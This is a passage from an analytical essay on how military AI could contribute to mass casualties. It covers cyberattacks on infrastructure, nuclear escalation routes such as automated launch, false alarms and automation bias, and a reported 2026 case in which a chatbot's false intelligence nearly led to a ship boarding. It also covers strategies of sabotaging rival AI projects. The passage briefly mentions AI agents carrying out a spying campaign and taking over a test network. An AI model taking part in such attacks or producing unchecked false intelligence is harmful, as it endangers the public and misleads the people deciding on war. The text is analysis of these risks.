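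These attackers mostly wanted money or a limited political effect, so the numbers may be a poor guide to how many people an attacker who wanted to kill could kill. Disasters that cut off power for months are a better guide. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity grid in September 2017, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 additional deaths over the next six months, about 0.09% of the island's 3.3 million people. At that rate, a similar disaster would have to strike about 1.1 billion people at once to kill a million.

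The comparison could overstate or understate the deaths from a cyberattack. The storm directly killed people and destroyed roads, homes and power lines, which a cyberattack would not do. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from elsewhere, and a worldwide attack would leave few places able to send help. Deaths might rise steeply once water and food ran out. Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress in 2015 that a year without electricity could kill up to 90% of Americans. No recorded disaster comes near that, and he was describing an outage in which much of the equipment had burned out. A cyberattack usually leaves most equipment intact, so engineers can restart it by hand if they still know how. Ukraine has also kept functioning through years of missile and drone strikes on its power stations, which did far more physical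 damage than any cyberattack has.

For a cyberattack alone to kill a million people, an AI agent would therefore have to disable vital services in many countries and keep them disabled for months. The AI Security Institute's results make it more plausible than it was in 2025 that an agent could disable those services, but they do not show that it could keep them disabled despite repeated repairs by people who knew it was there.

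### Defenders and self-restraint

Defenders would have AI too. In a 2025 DARPA contest, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 68%. Companies can also have AI check their code before attackers see it. Attackers benefit from delays in repair, because power and water companies may run old equipment for decades and cannot easily switch it off to install a fix. Dubber and Lazar recommend AI that watches for unusual behaviour, along with separate networks, paper records and manual controls such as hand-turned valves, which a self-copying agent cannot disable. They admit that most of this advice is old and that many operators have ignored it because of the cost.

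Governments also have reason to fear their own cyber weapons. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world and hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and is usually attributed to the United States and Israel, also spread beyond its target, but its makers had designed it to damage only one particular arrangement of machines and to stop spreading in June 2012. An AI agent that chose its own targets would be harder to limit in this way, and a great power whose economy runs on the same software as its enemy's would take an enormous risk by releasing one.

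This fear is weakest among the governments that Dubber and Lazar think have the strongest motive. A government that builds a dead hand expects to use it only when there is little left to lose, and an isolated country such as North Korea depends far less on the internet than its enemies do. Fear of the consequences also doesn't prevent accidents. Even an agent that killed few people directly could be very dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers, especially if it got into the networks that control their nuclear weapons.

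## How military AI could help start a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could kill a million people in an afternoon, whereas drone swarms and cyber weapons would have to operate on an enormous scale to kill as many. Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe of that size just by making their use more likely. Maas and colleagues describe six routes by which this might happen. In one, AI helps a state find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, which could tempt that state to attack first. The other five mostly involve mistakes, some of which people could make without AI.

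### Types of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict. Maas and colleagues use a scheme by James Johnson, a political scientist who studies AI and nuclear strategy, to classify the ways escalation could lead to nuclear war. Johnson distinguishes intentional escalation from unintentional escalation, which he divides into three types.

| Type | How it happens | Example |
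|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A state knowingly escalates because it expects to gain | A government believes it can destroy its enemy's missiles on the ground, and attacks |
| Inadvertent | A state acts on false information, or crosses a line it did not know mattered | A navy jams a satellite that it thinks serves only ships, but the satellite also carries its rival's nuclear orders |
| Catalytic | A third party's interference sets two nuclear powers against each other | During a crisis between India and Pakistan, a terrorist group feeds false signs of an attack into one side's warning system |
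| Accidental | Human and machine failures cause a launch without a deliberate, properly informed decision | A missile crew takes an exercise order for a real one and fires |

The boundary between inadvertent and accidental escalation is blurry. A president who launches missiles because of a false alarm has made a deliberate but misinformed decision, so the case could count as either. The simplest rule is to call escalation inadvertent if someone with the authority to launch decided to do so, and accidental if nobody did. The distinction matters because accurate information can prevent an inadvertent war, while locks and procedures do more to prevent an accidental one.

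### Automated launch and the Soviet Perimeter system

AI could most directly help start a nuclear war by taking part in the launch decision. A system could authorise an attack by itself, or it could choose targets and plan the strikes after a leader had given the order, without anyone checking its work. A false alarm or a software fault could then cause accidental escalation, in the form of a launch or a much larger attack than the leader wanted.

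The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s. Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership in Moscow. Officials would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the missile forces.

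Perimeter automated the judgement of whether an attack had taken place and whether the leaders were dead or cut off. People still decided whether to switch the system on and whether to launch. According to *The Dead Hand*, a history by the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

Perimeter has never launched a nuclear missile, but this is weak evidence of its reliability, because the conditions for using it have never arisen. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, argued that it made the world safer. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This argument is good as long as the sensors do not mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack and the officers in the bunker are free to refuse to launch. A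 Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Maas and colleagues find no definitive evidence that it remains in use.

Few governments seem to want to automate nuclear launch further than Perimeter did. Maas and colleagues cite assurances by senior American defence officials that a human will always take part in nuclear decisions, and they see no sign that China's military AI programmes are focused on automated launch. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Automation may also be technically difficult, because a system that picked nuclear targets would need many reliable images of things like mobile missile launchers, and few such images exist.

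In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their article from two years earlier on the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command. They report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This makes an automated American launch system unlikely in the near future. Less is publicly known about Russia.

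A promise that humans will make the launch decision also may not cover software that drafts target lists, and it does not prevent AI from supplying the information on which the human decides. Even Perimeter might be compatible with such a promise, because officers would have made the final decision to launch.

### Threats that nobody can call off

The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand, because newer weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. Their system would be defensive, as Perimeter was, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that a state could use automation to get its way by force.

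Threats between nuclear powers are often hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite devastating retaliation. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. NATO leaders might reasonably doubt that a Russian president would risk Russia's destruction over Estonia. They would have less reason to doubt the threat if a computer would launch the missiles even if the president no longer wanted to. Schwartz and Horowitz presented a scenario like this to British MPs and members of the public. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

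Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger because it gives governments a reason to automate despite the risks. The experiment may overstate how useful such a threat would be. Its participants could assume the automation was real, but a real government would have only its enemy's word for it, and the enemy could be bluffing or have kept an off switch. The threat also works only if the other side gives in. If NATO troops were already on their way, or if NATO had automated its own reply, Russia would have caused its own destruction. A government that was sure its opponents would give in might still automate, and a faulty sensor could then start the war.

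### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Even if humans still make every decision, AI could leave them less time to think. If AI speeds up an enemy's forces and a state's own warnings, commanders may feel that they have to respond faster too. Maas and colleagues add that a state may act in haste because it believes its rival has such systems, even if they don't exist. The likely result is inadvertent escalation, when leaders act on a report that nobody has had time to check, or accidental escalation, when a hurried crew makes a mistake.

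Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he had no proof and later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

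A machine that launched on the satellites' warning alone would have started a nuclear war that night. Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data, such as how the Americans would probably fight. But the case for human judgement is less clear than it first seems. A program that required confirmation from radar would not have launched either. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had reported it as genuine. He also thought it was lucky that he had been on duty, because he had a civilian education and his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders.

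### Whether AI would improve warning

A better system might have recognised that the 1983 alarm came from reflected sunlight. AI could also give leaders more time. If software did five minutes of analysis in one, a leader with fifteen minutes to respond would have fourteen left to decide instead of ten.

Suppose that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks, but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The chance that any given alarm is real is then:

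(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9% of alarms on an ordinary day would be real, so an officer should still assume that an alarm is false. But if a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand per day, about nine in ten alarms from the original system would be real, and an officer who dismissed them would usually be wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why the same alarm is much more dangerous in a tense year like 1983 than in a calm one.

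The risk of war by false alarm depends on how often false alarms occur and how often people act on them. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer but made officers twenty times more likely to act on each one, the risk would double. Petrov doubted his system partly because he knew its faults. An officer whose system had not failed for twenty years would have much less reason to doubt it.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some also had a computer that told them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to flag an event, students with the computer noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer gave wrong advice, most followed it even though the gauges contradicted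 it. Trained officers might do better than students, but the trained Patriot crews of 2003 did not overrule their computer in time. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect the problem to grow with language models, because people tend to assume that a system that writes like a person also reasons like one.

### Systems around nuclear command

Governments guard the core of nuclear command closely and hesitate to put AI into it. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) examines the less protected systems around it, where armed forces are more likely to use AI. These include satellites that relay messages and images, simulators that officers use to test plans, and the networks that bring news to officials. Maas and colleagues add electricity grids and the vehicles that carry warheads.

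As Avin and Amadae explain, engineers usually protect sensitive computers by reducing the attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can interact with a system. They might remove functions, restrict inputs, or disconnect the machine from every network. AI tends to enlarge the attack surface, because a system that perceives and adapts needs many functions and a lot of incoming data.

Systems that learn from data are also harder to inspect than systems that follow rules a programmer wrote. An attacker can sometimes construct an input, called an adversarial example, that reliably makes a learning system make a mistake. A pattern painted on the roof of a lorry might cause image-recognition software to label the lorry a missile launcher. Avin and Amadae knew of no robust defence against adversarial examples.

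A failure in one of these systems could cause a war even if the system had no part in ordering a launch. Many satellites and intelligence systems are "entangled", meaning they serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They tend to be less protected than purely nuclear systems, and an attacker may not know about their nuclear role. A state that disabled a satellite to blind its enemy's ships could also cut off the enemy's warning of a missile attack. The enemy might then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming, which would be inadvertent escalation.

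Avin and Amadae admit that it is not always easy to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. Entanglement is also older than AI, and a state could destroy a satellite with an ordinary missile. AI makes attacks cheaper and opens more systems to them, and it adds errors that can happen without an attacker.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

An enemy could use AI to attack a nuclear command system that contains no AI. In a scenario Avin and Amadae describe, one country uses machine learning to search another's trade, budget and procurement records for clues to the equipment in its nuclear systems. The attacker then obtains copies of that equipment's software and searches them for flaws automatically, for example by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of inputs to see which ones break it. Finally, it attacks through hijacked computers in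 other countries and disguises the traffic as normal. Spies could do all of this without AI, but Avin and Amadae expect AI to make it cheaper and harder to trace.

Maas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI in cyberattacks. The Chinese spying campaign of 2025, in which Claude did most of the work, suggests this is changing. The models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's test network in 2026 were far more capable.

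An attacker would probably find it easier to block a launch than to cause one, because a launch requires valid codes and several people acting together. Blocking one could still be dangerous. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut an American launch centre off from 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. This happened in peacetime, and engineers found the fault, but during a confrontation with Russia, officers might have suspected sabotage ahead of an attack, and the government might have fired its remaining missiles while it still could. The war would be inadvertent if the fault was accidental or the government misread the attacker's purpose, and catalytic if a third country had secretly caused the failure.

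Nuclear command systems are hard to hack, however. Their most sensitive parts have no connection to the internet, and some have been so old that few attackers would know how they worked. Until 2019 an American network for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Modernisation is removing the accidental protection that came with age, though AI may help to replace it. Scharre and Depp name the cybersecurity of nuclear command as one area where the Pentagon is still introducing AI. Maas and colleagues leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

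### A distorted picture of events

Besides their warning systems, leaders in a crisis rely on intelligence reports, the news and the other side's public statements, and AI can fill all three with convincing forgeries. Maas and colleagues draw on Marina Favaro, a nuclear policy researcher, who sorts new technologies by whether they "distort", "compress", "thwart" or "illuminate" the information decision-makers use.

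A false story has already provoked a nuclear threat without AI. In December 2016 a website published an invented report that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, but nothing came of it. A forged video of a president ordering an attack would be harder to ignore if a third country released it during a real crisis. The escalation would be catalytic if the forger wanted a war, and inadvertent if the video spread without any such plan and a government acted on it.

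Avin and Amadae describe a slower kind of manipulation. One country studies the officials, officers and potential recruits that another country's nuclear forces depend on, and uses automated trial and error to find messages that influence each of them. Cautious people might see stories about nuclear accidents, while people who dislike government spending might see what the weapons cost. The aim could be to cut the arsenal's funding, or to make the other country less likely to respond to an ambiguous warning with a nuclear attack. By itself, such a campaign would make a mistaken launch less likely. But a government that discovered it might stop trusting its own officers and automate more of their work.

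A forgery is unlikely to cause a launch by itself. Governments can check a claim against radar, their own spies' reports and satellite images, including commercial ones, and they can telephone the other side. In March 2022 a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, but it fooled few people, partly because he answered it the same day. False information is more dangerous when it comes from a source that officials trust, such as their own intelligence service, because they may not check it.

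### AI and the decision to go to war

A nuclear war could well begin as a conventional one, so AI would add to the risk if it made any war between nuclear powers more likely. Erskine and Miller argue that researchers studying military AI have concentrated on how armies fight and neglected how governments decide to go to war. They see two ways AI could affect that decision. Automated defences might act without human approval, for example when two countries' underwater drones clash or when a computer retaliates against a cyberattack. Decision-support systems might predict what an enemy will do or recommend a response, but leave the choice to people.

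Erskine and Miller call it "imminent and inevitable" that existing AI will contribute directly to decisions about going to war. Contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested software that predicts enemy attacks. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to supply AI for defence and national security. These examples show that the tools are within reach, but not that a president will inevitably use them to decide on war.

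Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will hand over responsibility to systems that only imitate judgement. In their view, a language model produces probable text and does not seek the truth. That underrates current models, but the worry applies even to a model that is usually right, because its reliability gives a busy official more reason to stop checking.

### The Chinese ship

CNN described a possible case of this on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an alarming intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. This was wrong, and the mistake came from a chatbot.

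According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated through the military. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

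AI did the analysis and drafted the report, but people made every decision. The analyst trusted the answer and passed it on, and commanders treated the report as sound, probably partly because it was formatted like any other piece of intelligence. The case fits Danzig's complaint that the human in the loop has to rely on information from the machine.

People also stopped the operation, and it matters why they looked again. If a closer check is routine before a boarding, the safeguards worked, although late. If somebody happened to have a doubt, the outcome depended on luck, as it did with Petrov. Either way, the officials had time for a second look, which a leader facing a missile warning might not have.

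Almost all of this account comes from four anonymous sources, and some details come from fewer. A CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes the description of the boarding party to two of them. Two sources also described the aircraft, but only one of them had described the boarding party. A single source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026).

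The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them. If the sources are right about the earlier errors, this one is less likely to be a freak event.

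### From a boarding to a nuclear war

The incident was still a long way from nuclear war. Nuclear forces play no part in the published accounts, and the operation ended before anyone reached the ship. A boarding would have led to nuclear war only if China had responded with force, the clash had grown into a war, and one side had used nuclear weapons. If each step had a one in ten chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of a boarding leading to nuclear war would be one in a thousand.

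Two past incidents suggest that even those odds are too high. In 1993 the United States wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces tracked it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China protested, but there was no fighting. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two governments resolved the dispute through diplomacy. But China is much stronger now, and an armed boarding during a war would be riskier than an inspection in a Saudi port.

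The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence services can make this mistake without AI. The chatbot made a false claim quick to produce and easy to believe. If many analysts work this way, such claims will reach commanders more often, and each one could lead two nuclear powers to clash by mistake. In Johnson's scheme, a war that began like this would be inadvertent. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not have prevented the error, because it arose in intelligence analysis. Scharre and Depp name intelligence analysis and planning as the Pentagon's most notable uses of AI in the war with Iran.

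## Fear of a rival's lead as a reason to attack first

A government might also start a nuclear war without any false alarm or forged report, because it thinks waiting would be worse. This intentional escalation features most in the last of the six routes that Maas and colleagues describe, in which AI upsets the balance between nuclear forces. AI could give a government a motive for what strategists call a pre-emptive attack, made because the attacker expects to be hit within hours or days, or for a preventive attack, made because it expects to be much weaker in a few years.

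### Why a nuclear first strike does not pay

Until 1945, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear missiles, it no longer has to. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. He compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger one.

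The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a state only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Nuclear powers therefore put missiles on submarines, on lorries that can leave their garages in a crisis, and in silos that withstand almost anything but a direct hit. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what an attacker would have to do: destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop the enemy from launching on the first warning, shoot down any missiles that survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

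Even a very capable attacker would probably miss some of its rival's nuclear weapons. If it had a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of sinking all ten. Each of Russia's newest missile submarines can carry 96 warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55% in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If the United States fired each interceptor at a different warhead, it would stop about 24 of the 96.

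### How AI could help to find the weapons

Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive by being hard to find. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI is taking this protection away. He compares the search to an app that American car insurers give customers a discount for using. The app records where and how fast the car is driven and how often it turns left, and from the pattern the insurer can tell whether the customer or a teenage child is driving. Missile launchers also move in patterns. Software could combine satellite images of the roads near a launcher's base with intercepted phone signals and drone footage to estimate where the launcher will be tomorrow.

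Maas and colleagues expect better and cheaper naval drones to make it easier to follow submarines. Pimpale adds that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and that certain space-based lasers can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, and the same radar could also search for mobile launchers on land.

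Missile defence has mostly been too expensive. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other side's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always overwhelm the defence. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the design work and paperwork in aerospace companies by the mid-2030s, and imagines interceptors at $100,000 each. That would be a hundredfold fall in price, but the forecast is for a tenfold fall. At $1 million, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the defender would still need several for each warhead, and more for decoys.

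### When striking first looks cheaper

Some invented numbers show how better tracking could make an attack more tempting. Suppose that peace costs a state 0, being struck first costs it 100, and striking first costs it 60, because the enemy could still retaliate with some of its weapons. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting costs 100p on average. Striking first costs 60 whatever the enemy was planning, so it is the cheaper choice when:

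100p > 60, so p > 0.6

The state should attack only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. Suppose better tracking lets it destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, which cuts the loss from striking first to 20 and lowers the threshold to 20%. A government that put the chance of an attack at 30% would have waited before but would now strike.

The other side's calculation also changes if it can no longer count on retaliating. The harm it would suffer from being struck first might rise from 100 to 150, because the attacker could then make any demand it liked. The other side's threshold for attacking first would fall from 60% to 40%, even though its own weapons have not improved. Each government also knows that the other has become more willing to attack, which gives it another reason to expect an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear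 of surprise attack.

The thresholds matter only in a crisis, when 30% might seem like a reasonable estimate of the chance of an attack. On an ordinary day, both governments put that chance far below either threshold.

The model allows a government only two choices, to strike or to wait. A real government could also send more submarines to sea, call the other side or back down. Some precautions are risky. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so moving them out in a crisis would protect them but might look like preparation for an attack.

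The model also assumes that the losses from striking first are known in advance. An average loss of 20 might be a 90% chance of no retaliation and a 10% chance of losses worth 200, a gamble that a cautious leader would probably refuse. The model also leaves out moral revulsion at killing millions of people. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken, because very accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and perhaps kill tens of thousands instead.

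### Whether the power to retaliate would survive

Fearon doubts that AI will make a first strike look that safe. An attack on a large nuclear force would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so he thinks even a superintelligence could not give a president a reliable estimate of the attack's chances of success. The defender can also keep changing what an attacker must plan for by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly, and choosing its moves by coin toss, which no computer can predict. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy vessel could follow them.

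Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

The sea also protects submarines. Radio waves and light fade quickly in water, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes the ocean as vast and noisy. An underwater drone that could detect a submarine five kilometres away would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching 10 million square kilometres, a small part of the Pacific, would take more than 127,000 drones. An attacker could instead try to follow each submarine from its port, but a battery-powered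 drone cannot keep up with a nuclear-powered vessel for weeks. The submarine can also dive below the reach of Pimpale's lasers.

Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology. Maas and colleagues mention organisational and cultural resistance, the difficulty of buying from private technology companies, and accidents with early systems that discourage commanders. Hegseth's order to field new AI models within 30 days may speed up the adoption of software, but satellites and drone fleets still need factories, launches and trained crews. Rivals would see much of this happening and have years to respond.

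Pimpale answers that countermeasures cost money. If AI made the attacker's weapons much cheaper, the defender might pay more for each new silo than the attacker paid to destroy it. That would be a serious problem for a state that relied on silos, but decoys and hidden weapons are cheap, and Bracken himself observes that rivals soon copy or counter any technological advantage. Fearon's case is therefore strong for the United States, Russia and China, but weaker for Pakistan or North Korea, which have far smaller arsenals and no established fleet of missile submarines.

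Fearon accepts that the world could become more dangerous even if states can still retaliate. Some of his countermeasures are alarming, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities or missiles that cannot be recalled after launch. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that constant surveillance of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers could set off an arms race. Bracken also expected an arms race in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), because a state can offset a rival's better tracking by building more missiles.

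### Why a declining power might fight now

A state that starts a preventive war does not think its enemy is about to strike. In a 1995 article on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, Fearon attributed preventive war to a commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot make a believable promise about its future behaviour.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each could expect 40. Both would rather split it equally and get 50. But suppose one of them will soon be strong enough to win nine wars out of ten. It could then expect 80 from a war and would not settle for less, which leaves the other with at most 20. The declining state does better by fighting now, when it can expect 40. The rising state could promise to respect the equal split, and might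 mean it, but nobody could enforce the promise once it had grown strong.

A government that expected its rival to build a superintelligence first might see itself as the declining state. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not comfort Russia, for example. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before building a superintelligence that would bind it afterwards. One possible exception, Delaney says, is that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to replace it with an AI that would help. But the United States might be unwilling to restrict itself that much, and China would have to be able to verify the restrictions. Rendall and colleagues also raise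 the possibility that advanced AI could help states make binding commitments.

In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, and asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

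Attacking American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, especially while many officials still think of superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan is another danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two countries might fight over it anyway.

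Fearon argues that a declining state has a reason to fight only if it expects a large shift in power, and he thinks AI will not produce one against a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the same Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, adds that China might be content to let the United States develop AI first, and then to steal the results and put them to better use.

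### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would not wait to find out whether Fearon was right, and that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, which is nuclear deterrence between states that can each destroy the other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when it advertised the need to win the "AI War".

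The sabotage could begin with hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run and end with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will practise MAIM anyway and should make it safer. States would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, agree on a ladder of responses, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that only a major attack could stop the work there. The main activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses a similar arrangement, adds that a state might sabotage a project for fear that the rival would lose control of its AI. That motive would remain even if the rival's promises were believable.

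Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the best AI depends on a few huge data centres that are too hot to hide easily, on laboratories with lax security, and on fragile chip supplies. Sabotage could delay a project by months without destroying a whole industry.

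It may be harder to know when to act against a rival's AI development than against a nuclear threat. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than MAIM's supporters admit. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research in near-paranoia.

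Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work too. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. Minor sabotage could also warn a rival that it was approaching a limit. The comparison with the grid is not very convincing, because a government knows when its power grid fails, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other from outside.

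Two more objections concern timing and incentives. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, thinks that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr, argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage would still slow a determined state, because it would have to spend money protecting its data centres.

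The broadest reply from MAIM's proponents is that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is fair, but Mazarr argues that making sabotage official policy would add to them. In nuclear deterrence, each side is safer because the other cannot gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect data centres instead of leaving them exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience.

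The choice depends largely on how AI develops. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so no single moment would give one country absolute dominance. If progress were sudden, a promise not to attack would be least believable when it was most needed. The automation of AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter, may be near. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) quotes technologists who warned in July that they "could be close to automating AI research".

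Delaney tries to put odds on the proposal, using the case in which the United States leads and China responds:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

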